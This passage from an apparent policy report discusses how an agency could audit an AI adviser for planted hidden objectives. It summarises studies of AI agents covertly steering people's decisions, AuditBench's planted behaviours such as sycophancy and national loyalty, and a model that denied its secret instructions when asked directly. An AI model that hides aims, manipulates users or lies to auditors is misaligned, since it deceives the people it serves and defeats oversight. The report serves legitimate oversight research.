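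A later trial, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), found that steering can work without recognisable tricks. The 233 participants rated several options before and after talking to an AI agent. Agents with a hidden incentive moved people's ratings toward harmful options and away from beneficial ones. Agents that also used established manipulation strategies did no additional harm. An auditor who searches the adviser's text for flattery or false urgency could therefore miss the influence. Such a search could also have missed it in the earlier budgeting experiment, where slanted chatbots worked mainly through emphasis. However, the trial measured preferences in set scenarios, and professionals making real decisions may respond less.

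Advice does not always change what people decide, even when they like it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how they split the money. But the researchers had promised that there was no deception, and they did not give the AI a hidden aim. People may also have firmer views about their own money than a caseworker has about a borderline file.

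An agency could run its own version of such a test on archived files, with volunteers who agree in advance that the agency may withhold some details. It could end the test as *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) does, by telling participants what the AI's hidden incentive was, asking them whether it was morally wrong, and fully explaining the study.

### Auditors who look for planted objectives

Researchers can test auditors by planting an objective in a model and asking them to find it. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, describes one such exercise. Only auditors with access to both the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, found the objective. A team that could only question the model failed. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that other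 audits that relied only on questions have also missed narrow hidden loyalties.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, *AuditBench*, with more complicated results. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring too readily to users or being loyal to a particular country. An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

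| What the AI auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and the results of a standard set of automated tests | 30.9% |
| Chat and a second model that wrote many varied prompts (best version) | 58.0% |
| Chat and a tool that altered the model's internal activity (worst version) | 22.3% |

Tools that examined or altered a model's internal activity helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best prompting tools. The successful auditors in the exercise that the Foundation describes also had the training data, so the two results don't conflict. A more capable auditor than Haiku might also make better use of internal access. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their AI auditor often failed to use a tool or drew the wrong conclusion from relevant evidence.

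The automated tests did worse overall but were better at finding some behaviours. The auditor identified models that deferred to users in 17 of 64 attempts with ordinary chat and in 41 with the test results. It identified a hidden concern with animal welfare in 60 attempts with chat and in 37 with the test results. An agency worried about an adviser that flatters its managers should therefore choose tests that are good at detecting flattery instead of relying on an auditor's average success rate.

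In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), Li, Phuong and Tan tested whether training could make GPT-4.1 disclose hidden objectives. They gave the model secret instructions alongside its normal task. In one task, it had to book conference flights while secretly using only American Airlines, even though that cost far more. When asked directly whether it had a hidden objective, the model always denied it. They then trained it on 770 short examples of honestly saying whether an earlier answer was true. After training, it admitted its hidden objectives almost every time and falsely confessed to having one in at most 1% of cases. The F1 score, which combines the share of objectives found with the share of accusations that are correct, rose from 0 to 0.98.

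This result is impressive, but the secret was in the model's instructions, which a customer could demand to see. The experiment doesn't show that the method would reveal an aim learned in training. An agency would also need the vendor to retrain a copy of the adviser, and would need evidence that the copy still had the same aims as the version its caseworkers use.

### What a clean audit is worth

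Suppose one adviser in 100 has a hidden objective, and an audit detects 58% of such advisers with no false alarms. If it finds nothing in the agency's adviser, the chance that the adviser has a hidden objective falls from 1% to about 0.4%. An audit that detects 35.5% would lower it only to about 0.65%. Real audits may be less informative, because the AuditBench investigator knew that every model had something to find, and nobody had to decide which of its ten guesses was right.

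The agency could ask an outside team to test its auditors on several copies of the adviser, some with a planted objective and some without. The unaltered copies would show how often the auditors raise false alarms. Even if the auditors found ten out of ten planted objectives, their true success rate could plausibly be as low as 74%.

Because no audit can rule out a narrow objective, the agency should also protect the decisions most worth steering. It could choose the 100 applications a year in which powerful outsiders have the most at stake, and have a second caseworker decide each one without AI advice. At half an hour per file, that would take 50 hours. A disagreement would give the agency a reason to examine the advice before sending the letter, though it wouldn't prove steering.

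### Who should test the adviser?

The vendor knows its model best but has an interest in a clean result. Paying an outside firm only partly solves this conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic acknowledges pooled or government funding would be better.

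Government testing also involves a conflict of interest, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. In the United States, the bodies now able to test models for hidden loyalties belong to the executive branch, which also buys AI, licenses exports of the chips that companies need and enforces competition law. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. The Foundation argues that the executive therefore has the means and motive to obtain models that favour it, and that companies may anticipate its wishes without an order. It wants Congress to assign the testing to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, or to a new body outside the president's control.

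The Foundation gives no example of an administration that has planted such a loyalty. The precedent it cites is the Biden White House's pressure on social media companies to remove posts. Two courts thought this was probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed them on procedural grounds. The episode shows why a government might be tempted to pressure a technology company, but removing posts is very different from altering a model's aims.

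The best argument for keeping the executive involved is that it has capabilities a legislature's auditor would take years to build. IAPS recommends exercises in which intelligence agencies test the security of AI companies' infrastructure and private security firms try to compromise the models. Intelligence agencies also know more about foreign attackers than such an auditor would. The Foundation warns that access to test a model can be used to influence it. That risk would apply to Congress too, since the majority party has its own interests.

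This is a good reason not to replace executive testing, but it doesn't remove the conflict. The Foundation accepts that the executive has every incentive to look for loyalty to a vendor or a foreign state. The executive has little incentive to look for loyalty to itself. In the earlier example, a ministry privately asked the vendor to make the licensing adviser stricter. The ministry's own testers would have little reason to report that, so a legislature's auditor should check for it, with outside technical help if necessary.

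### The access outsiders had in late 2026

Outside evaluators gained much closer access to AI companies in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto its conclusions.

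Anthropic can still remove confidential details. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose which important findings depended on redacted evidence, but readers can't check the reasoning for themselves. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they were concerned about trade secrets.

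In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as outside assessors. Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

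Critics told NPR that this fell short of the access OpenAI had promised in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before it talks substantively with employees who aren't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Apollo did secure the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

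This access could help reveal a problem that arises while a company is building a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late for some risks. But a licensing agency's AI adviser also includes instructions, a document search and settings that someone may add or change after the evaluators have left. To cover those, the agency's contract would have to let an independent auditor inspect the standing instructions, test the installed system without notice and publish a list of whatever the vendor refused to show.
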